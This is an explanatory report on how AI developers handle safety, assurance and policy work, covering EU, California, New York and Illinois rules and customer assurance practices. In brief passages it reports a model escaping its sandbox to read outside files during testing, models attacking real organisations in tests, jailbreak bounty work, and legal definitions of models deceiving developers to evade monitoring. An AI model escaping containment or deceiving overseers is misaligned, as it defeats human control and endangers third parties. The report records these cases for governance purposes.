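# How AI developers organise safety, assurance and policy work for regulators and customers

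## What do safety, assurance and policy teams at an AI developer do?

An AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models or builds products on them. The largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are also called labs. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. *Frontier AI regulation*, a paper OpenAI published in July 2023, gave an early definition of them as highly capable models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". According to the paper, they are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and the abilities spread. Laws often identify these models by the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure than how dangerous they are.

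Regulators and customers both want to know whether a model is safe enough to use. Regulators care about serious harm to the public and whether the developer obeys the law. Customers, such as a bank or government department that wants to run its own work on the model, also care whether the product does what the seller promised and keeps their data private. Both groups depend on the developer for this information because it holds the model, the test results and the records of what went wrong.

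The work of answering regulators and customers falls into three functions. Safety staff find, measure and reduce the harm a model could do. Assurance staff give others evidence that a product or the company's controls work as claimed. Policy staff track and help shape the rules, turn them into internal requirements and deal with officials. These functions are not always separate departments, and one team often does part of another's work.

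### Safety: tests and safeguards

Safety staff usually start by describing how a model could contribute to a disaster, for instance by coaching an amateur through making a known pathogen, and working out which abilities the model would need. They then write evaluations, which are sets of tasks that measure those abilities. They also do red-teaming, which the *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from NTIA, a technology agency in the US Commerce Department, defines as a structured effort to find flaws in a system, most often by people who play the attacker.

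OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts or tools may later reveal more ability. OpenAI also runs quick automated tests before release. A low score on some of them helps to rule out a dangerous level of ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so staff go on to weigh expert red-teaming and more resource-intensive outside evaluations. The final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence.

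Safety work also produces safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, screen conversations with separate AI systems, limit the riskiest abilities to vetted users, and watch for abuse after release. The risk that remains after these measures is called residual risk. OpenAI's stated rule is not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds the acceptable level.

Several teams share safety, assurance and policy work. In early 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described a preparedness team that forecast and measured catastrophic risks, and research teams that worked on making models reliable and faithful to human intent. Platform safety teams wrote and enforced the usage policies, monitored how people used the models, and shared what they learned with the other teams.

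### Assurance: evidence that others can rely on

A safety researcher's finding that a model cannot plan a cyberattack becomes assurance when people who were not involved in the test have good reason to believe it. They need to know who ran the test, which version of the model was tested, and what the test left out.

Definitions of assurance differ on whether the evidence should be about the AI system or the company. The NTIA says assurance provides "justified confidence" that an AI system works in a trustworthy fashion and as claimed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from the auditing profession: evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. A developer needs both kinds of assurance, because a model could pass every test while the company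 left the model's files open to theft.

The main document about the product is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its test results and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages. The two names refer to one model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic tested it in seven areas, including cyberattack skills, weapons knowledge and what it calls model welfare, and some of the published results were unfavourable. The model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare expert needed to make a novel one. During an outside partner's test, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic also raised its estimate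 of the risk that the model's own misbehaviour would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The company ran most of the evaluations itself and says that outside testers' input informed its decision to launch.

Cards can change after publication. In the changelog to the preceding model's card, Anthropic (2026) records that on June 25 it corrected the summary's rating of the same risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. Such an error matters because an outsider may read only the summary.

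A system card is public, while the model report is the safety and security document that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks a developer to give the EU's AI Office.

Much of the evidence about the company itself consists of security certificates and audit reports, such as certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor assesses whether a firm's data controls work. Gomez and colleagues found that outside specialists test particular model abilities at frontier developers and auditors examine security. They found little evidence that anyone checks the wider governance or whether the company follows its own safety rules. Internal audit, a team that tests the company's controls independently of management and reports to the board, could check both. It is already standard at listed companies and financial firms,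 and Gomez and colleagues propose a design for bringing it to AI developers.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives an everyday example of a similar gap. A standard that covers only the cord of a coffee pot cannot give confidence in the pot's electrical safety, because it does not cover the heating element.

### Policy: rules in, representation out

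Part of a policy team's work is to decide what the general duties set by legislatures and regulators mean for the people who build and release models. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to do this for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code of Practice. Under the framework, the company decides every six months whether the model reports for its most capable models need updating, reviews the whole framework at least once a year, and publishes any material change within 30 days.

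Outside rules can also add to the risks a company studies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that also tests models, lists three kinds of risk in OpenAI's own voluntary framework: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators adds harmful manipulation, which is the use of a model to distort opinion or undermine elections. The EU Code requires signatories to consider this risk, and OpenAI acknowledges in the document that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it.

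The outward-facing half of policy work is dealing with officials and legislators. In a 2026 statement of its aims, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States and backed four California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people and safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats. A statement is public messaging if it is meant only to influence opinion and sets no requirement inside the company.

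### Neighbouring departments

Outsiders easily confuse four other departments with these teams because their work is closely related. Security staff protect the company's systems, above all the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. This counts as safety work when theft would put a dangerous model in the wrong hands, and it provides assurance evidence when an auditor certifies it. Lawyers interpret the company's duties and assess its legal exposure if it fails to meet them. Compliance staff check that the company meets existing requirements, and communications staff speak to the press and the public.

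On paper, the boundaries between safety, assurance and policy teams are blurred. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel of leaders), heads of safety systems and preparedness, chief information security officer, chief compliance officer, general counsel and executives can all propose changes to its governance framework, and the legal department runs the process. The list includes no head of policy or head of assurance, so lawyers and compliance officers appear to do much of OpenAI's internal policy work. Companies often divide responsibility among such groups using a scheme known as the three lines model, which is a separate matter from what each group produces.

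### First-, second- and third-party assurance

Evidence also differs by who gathered it. The standard vocabulary comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, which Carnahan and Phelps explain:

- **First-party:** the organisation that provides the product checks it. Anthropic's in-house evaluations belong here. So does internal audit, however independent of management, because the auditors work for the same organisation.
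- **Second-party:** somebody with a user's interest in the product checks it, as when a bank tries out a model on its own documents before signing a contract.
- **Third-party:** a body independent of both the provider and the users does the checking.

The same vocabulary distinguishes testing and auditing, which produce information, from attestation, which is a statement that a product has met a specified requirement. An attestation by the supplier is a declaration, and one by an independent body is a certification. According to Carnahan and Phelps, declarations generally suit cases where the consequences of a failure are low, or where there are penalties and ways to remove a bad product from the market. A system card resembles a supplier's declaration because the seller issues it, but it covers some of the gravest risks a product can carry and is not made against a fixed requirement. The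 UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that technical standards for AI are still developing, so it is unclear what standards AI systems and the people who assess them should meet.

Other writers use the labels "second-party" and "third-party" more loosely. The NTIA uses "second party" for an auditor the company hires, not for a customer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) counts as third-party any assessor outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include an employee of the same company who works on another team. Anyone who sees "third-party tested" in a sales document should therefore ask who employs the tester. According to the UK government, people care as much about which organisation did the assurance as about the process.

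### One release from start to finish

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 drew on all three functions within a few weeks. For safety, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how the company built classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier fires, an older model answers instead, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. For assurance, Anthropic invited outsiders to break these defences. A bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, a technique that lets a user act as if the safeguards were absent, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic published both findings, with fuller results in a system card. Customers with early access, including the payments company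 Stripe, ran their own second-party checks, though their published comments concern the model's usefulness far more than its safety. Policy work included consulting the US government about who should get Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both versions. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Restoring access took both policy and safety work. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, on two weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The controls ended on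 June 30, and users had the model again the next day.

### From moderation to published frameworks

The work grew out of two older activities. Researchers studied how to make models reliable and responsive to human intent, while moderation staff, like those at social media companies, wrote usage rules and removed people who broke them. Neither required a company to say in advance what it would do if a model became dangerous.

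A safety framework is a company's published set of rules for assessing severe risks and deciding which safeguards a model needs. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. In a framework, a company names a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk. It tests for that level and commits to particular protections if the model reaches it. In the stronger versions, the company also commits to stop if the protections are not ready.

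OpenAI followed with its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which is dated December 18, 2023 in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. The framework set up the preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI scored each risk before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could continue development only if that score was "high" or lower. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* starts instead from the model's raw ability. A model that reaches the "High" threshold can be released once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and one that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

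In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had done so. All twelve had safeguards for deployed models and some arrangement for accountability. Nine stated conditions for halting a deployment, and eight for halting development. Only seven said they would try to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it. Without this, a developer can fail to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

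Writing a safety framework began as a voluntary practice and is now partly a legal requirement. California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework, and the leading labs have responded by keeping two. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet the legal baseline and kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach. The voluntary frameworks do not depend on the computing thresholds in the laws, so they can apply to models that the legal frameworks leave out.

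## What do regulators require AI developers to show, and why?

The European Union and California now require developers to disclose much of what they once published by choice, and New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws focus on disclosure and mostly leave developers to decide what level of safety is enough.

### Why regulators ask

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else. An outside researcher can query a released model but cannot see its earlier versions or the logs of the company's own staff using it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, describes how the state addresses this problem. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can then check their claims.

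A safety failure can also hurt people who never bought the product. A customer who buys faulty accounting software can sue the seller or switch to a rival. The victims of a disease outbreak that a model helped to start may never have dealt with the developer, which could probably pay for only a small part of the damage. The developer therefore has a weaker commercial interest in preventing such a disaster than the public does, and its customers have little reason to push it to do more.

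Regulators also lack an accident record for AI. Aviation authorities can draw on decades of crash investigations when they decide what to require of a new aircraft. AI changes so fast that officials face what Ziosi calls an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Requiring developers to report incidents is one way to start building such a record.

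California's legislature gave a further reason in the findings that open its act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some companies reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. METR's comparison of the published frameworks also suggests this.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

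The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, includes rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other businesses often build into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it, give information to the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act places heavier duties on the most advanced models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a reprint of a European Commission announcement, puts the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) during training. There is no revenue threshold, so a small company with a large enough model has the same duties as Google. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks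 it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

These rules took effect for new models on August 2, 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not enforce any of the general-purpose rules until August 2, 2026.

The Act states the duties in broad terms, and the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and show this by other means.

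The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is not on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The safety and security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives its timetable:

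- The provider confirms its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days.
- It submits a model report before release and updates it as the risks change.
- It reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner after a serious incident or a near miss.
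- It keeps its records of safety and risk management for at least ten years.

Signatories also agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable", but has to justify them to the AI Office.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

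The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules for general-purpose AI up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### The EU's rules for high-risk products

The AI Act has separate duties for high-risk AI systems. These apply based on a product's purpose, regardless of how much computing went into it. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, mark exams or help to run critical infrastructure. The category also includes AI safety components in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices and machinery.

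Most of these duties fall on the company that puts the finished system on the market. They apply to a lab that sells its own recruitment tool, but usually not to one that only sells access to a general-purpose model. The lab's customers may need its help, though, because a firm that builds a credit-scoring product on the lab's model has to document how the product works.

The provider must run a quality-management system, a set of written procedures, with people responsible for each, covering design, testing, data handling, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Medical device makers have worked this way for decades. The provider must also keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before the product goes on sale. For most stand-alone uses, the provider does the assessment itself, so it is first-party assurance.

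These duties have not started yet. The original Act set August 2, 2026 as the date for stand-alone uses and August 2, 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, backed a delay to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models and banned practices began in August 2026, as did new transparency requirements for certain AI systems.

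### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on September 29, 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

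The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

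Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

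Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of the company using its own models internally. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but must keep the full version for five years. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use.

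A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to the model weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
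- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These definitions leave out many incidents. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. A model's break-in to another company's network during a test would probably not be reportable either, unless the model had deceived its developer or the damage was enormous.

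Penalties under California's SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. A large developer is liable for missing documents, unreported incidents, and materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is also liable for failing to follow its own framework, whereas before SB 53 a company that dropped a published safety commitment mainly risked embarrassment.

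The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue just over the $500 million threshold would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation, compared with 3% in the EU. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its bill analysis that amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. Other changes narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and replaced publication of the internal-use assessments with confidential summaries.

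### New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed amendments that replaced the original text with one modelled on California's law.

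The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same compute and revenue thresholds, ten framework topics, transparency reports and definition of a critical safety incident as California's SB 53. It differs mainly in speed and supervision. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, and therefore cannot gain time by leaving an investigation unfinished. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same in both laws.

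New York also requires large developers to register. They must file a disclosure statement naming their main owners and three contacts, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's costs of running the scheme. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT, will administer the law and can write further rules. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened its registration portal, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Penalties, which also apply only to large developers, are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

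Illinois has enacted a third law on the same pattern, SB 315, which has a 72-hour reporting deadline and the same scale of penalties as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have another year before they must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. California also passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. With three large states using nearly identical definitions, Davis Wright Tremaine considers the template a national standard in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that also rely on published safety frameworks.

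### Enforcement so far

The European Commission acted first. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which cannot be right because Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

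Some of the requests were about safety, specifically how providers protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor them after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The requests for information followed incidents in which models from several developers attacked real organisations during tests. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss news report from cash.ch, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. It quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that companies should not put a system on the market that they themselves call very dangerous.

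A legal dispute may follow over whether the AI Act covers models in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model that attacked somebody while still in testing. A Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. SB 53 avoids part of this problem because the framework and quarterly summaries it requires cover internal use.

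An information request is an early step. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can itself evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a provider for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. The Commission does not appear to have issued any fines under the general-purpose AI rules as of early December 2026.

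The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before the office's powers took effect, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can also draw on a panel of scientific experts and on outside tips. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a channel for businesses that build on a model to report its provider.

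In the United States, no penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. New York cannot enforce its RAISE Act until January, though its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no statute that overrides state AI laws, and only such a statute would displace California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the other routes the Trump administration has tried. An executive order of December 11, 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In a March 2026 framework, the White House called for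 a single light national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override some state laws. The privacy group EPIC maintains that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override them.

Federal pressure has still affected state AI legislation. While xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI act, the state replaced it with a weaker one. In Utah, a bill with the same compute threshold as California's died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

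The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which representatives from both parties introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. In November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a change that would preserve more protective state laws. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the version that protects state laws looks more likely to advance in 2027. President Trump could still veto it.

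### Does the paperwork reduce risk?

Critics object that these laws are costly and make companies produce documents without making any model safer. Matt Schruers, who heads the tech trade group CCIA, says conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some services out of certain states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). CCIA's economist estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed speed-up in AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

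The cost argument has some force against state AI legislation as a whole, since CCIA counted 131 acts in 2025 alone, but it is weak against the frontier laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds, although the number could grow quickly by 2030. Those companies were mostly writing frameworks and system cards already, and the state laws accept a system card as the transparency report. Different reporting deadlines are a nuisance, but a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day one.

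None of the three state laws sets a minimum level of protection, so doubts about whether they improve safety are hard to answer. A developer can satisfy SB 53 with a modest framework, and because the state can fine developers for breaking their own rules, their lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes the best-known argument, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this view, the law's main achievement is to hold developers to the safety commitments they have made. Ziosi adds that disclosure gives lawmakers evidence for writing better rules later, and that California still needs stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reporting.

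Nobody can yet show that the laws have lowered the risk. California will publish anonymised incident figures every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Those reports may contain little, because the definition of a critical safety incident excludes most near misses, from which aviation authorities have learned a great deal. For now, the stronger argument for the laws is that they give officials a right to documents that developers previously shared only voluntarily.

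Whatever their effect on risk, the laws create work that particular people in the company have to do:

| Duty | Where it applies | Job it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Determine whether the law covers the model and the company | EU, California, New York | Researchers keep a running count of training compute, finance staff track group revenue, and lawyers record the conclusion |
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | EU | Legal or policy staff watch the compute count and file the notice |
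| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | California, New York; the Code requires one for the AI Office | Safety, security and legal staff write it, and a manager runs the yearly review and records each change |
| Report on each new model | EU, California, New York | Evaluation staff finish their tests before launch, and writers turn the results into a system card or model report |
| Summarise the risks of internal use | California, New York | Safety staff assess models that only employees use, usually every quarter |
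| Report serious incidents | EU Code: 2 to 15 days; California: 15 days; New York: 72 hours; both states: 24 hours if life is in danger | An on-call team decides quickly whether an event qualifies and has authority to file |
| Avoid false or misleading safety statements | California, New York | Lawyers check public statements about catastrophic risk against the test results |
| Register, name contacts and pay fees | New York | Regulatory staff keep the filing current and answer the state's questions |
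| Give model documentation to businesses that build on the model | EU; 14 days under the Code | Product and documentation staff maintain a version fit for customers |
| Answer formal information requests | EU | Compliance staff keep records in order, and lawyers check each answer before it goes out |
| Run a quality-management system | EU high-risk products, from December 2027 | A quality manager maintains the procedures and checks that product teams follow them |

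## What assurance do business and government customers ask for?

Customers ask AI developers for different evidence from what California and New York require. Their requests are mostly about data, reliability and who pays when something goes wrong. Developers have a strong reason to answer, because an unsatisfied customer can go elsewhere.

### Why buyers ask

A bank that uses an AI tool to summarise loan files is still responsible for the lending decisions it bases on the summaries. In June 2023, the three main federal bank regulators in the United States (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) issued joint guidance stating that hiring a supplier does not reduce a bank's duty to operate safely and obey the law. The guidance covers planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, and the regulators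 expect the most care where a supplier's failure could badly hurt the bank or its customers. The guidance is not binding law, but bank examiners work from it, so the bank's purchasing staff put the same questions to the supplier.

The EU makes some of this assurance compulsory for financial firms. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a firm's contract with a technology supplier must state where the supplier processes data and oblige it to help when an incident occurs. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm and its supervisors must also have the right to inspect the supplier, and the firm needs a plan for leaving it.

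Buyers also answer to their own clients. A law firm holds privileged documents, and a drug company holds safety reports about patients. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) explains that when a supplier starts to store such material, the customer has to notify all of its clients and update its contracts with them. Many of these customers must also follow rules about who may see the data.

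Insurance is another reason buyers ask for assurance, because they want to know who would cover a large loss. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. A supplier's promise to compensate its customers also depends on whether it has the money to pay.

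### Questionnaires and contract terms

Buyers usually begin by sending the supplier a security questionnaire, a long list of questions about staff access, encryption, backups, subcontractors, how quickly the supplier reports a breach, and similar matters. Many start from a shared template, such as the one published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and add questions about AI, including whether the supplier trains on customer data, which company's model the product runs on, and how the supplier tests for wrong answers. The answers are first-party assurance, since the supplier writes them. They help the buyer mainly by giving it grounds for a later claim if an answer is false, especially if the contract refers to the questionnaire.

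The contract then makes some of those answers binding. Its data clauses usually cover whether the supplier may train on the customer's material, how long and where the supplier keeps it, and which subcontractors can see it. Liability clauses cap what the supplier will pay, often at an amount tied to a year's fees, with higher limits for data breaches. Some contracts also require the supplier to defend the customer against copyright claims. Audit clauses let the customer or its regulator examine the supplier's records. Large cloud and AI suppliers try to satisfy audit clauses with an existing audit report, because they could not host a separate inspection for every customer.

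A clause on model changes is more specific to AI. A supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight, making the buyer's earlier tests out of date. Careful buyers therefore ask for notice and for access to the old version while they test the new one.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Buyers ask for SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates because an outsider has done the checking. These documents cover how the company manages itself and do not certify how a model will behave.

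SOC 2 is a reporting scheme from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes its system and the controls that protect it, and an independent accounting firm examines both. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity", which means that the system processes data completely and accurately enough to meet the company's own objectives.

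A Type I report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three and twelve months. To test a rule that former employees lose access within a day, for instance, the auditor might take a sample of people who left during the period and check when the company closed each account. The report lists the tests and any failures. An auditor can give a favourable opinion even though some tests failed, so a customer should read the test results as well as the opinion.

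A SOC 2 Type II report covers a past period, and the company can leave its own suppliers out of the examination, as many do with their cloud host. An AI company could likewise leave out the lab whose model it uses. Processing integrity is the category closest to the quality of an AI product's answers, but it is optional, and the auditor judges it against the company's own objectives. A SOC 2 auditor does not try to make the model produce dangerous instructions or measure how often it invents facts.

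A company seeking an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate must assess its security risks, choose controls to deal with them, audit itself and correct what it finds. ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone. A certification body reviews the company's documents, checks whether staff follow them, and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which might be the whole company or a single office, and a companion document lists the controls the company has left out, so buyers should ask for both documents.

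ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company must assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, consider their effects on people and society, and manage them from design to retirement. The certification cycle is the same as for ISO/IEC 27001. The auditor checks that the company has a working process for finding and treating risks, but the standard sets no maximum error rate and doesn't list abilities that a model must not have. A company whose chatbot gave a wrong answer one time in twenty could be certified, provided it had identified the problem, decided what to do about it and kept the records.

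In its governance framework, OpenAI describes its security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards and "supported by" SOC 2 Type II evaluations. It describes its approach to AI risk as informed by ISO 42001. A company can align itself with a standard without an outside audit, so a buyer who needs a certificate should ask to see one. The US bank guidance says a bank can use audit reports and certificates in its due diligence, but should consider whether they cover the service it is buying.

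### Tests for the buyer's own use

Buyers can answer many of their questions only by testing the product on their own work. A system card may report that a model does well on a general test of reasoning, but a hospital wants to know whether the model can read its discharge notes, with their local abbreviations. The buyer therefore collects examples with known answers, runs the product on them and decides what error rate it can accept.

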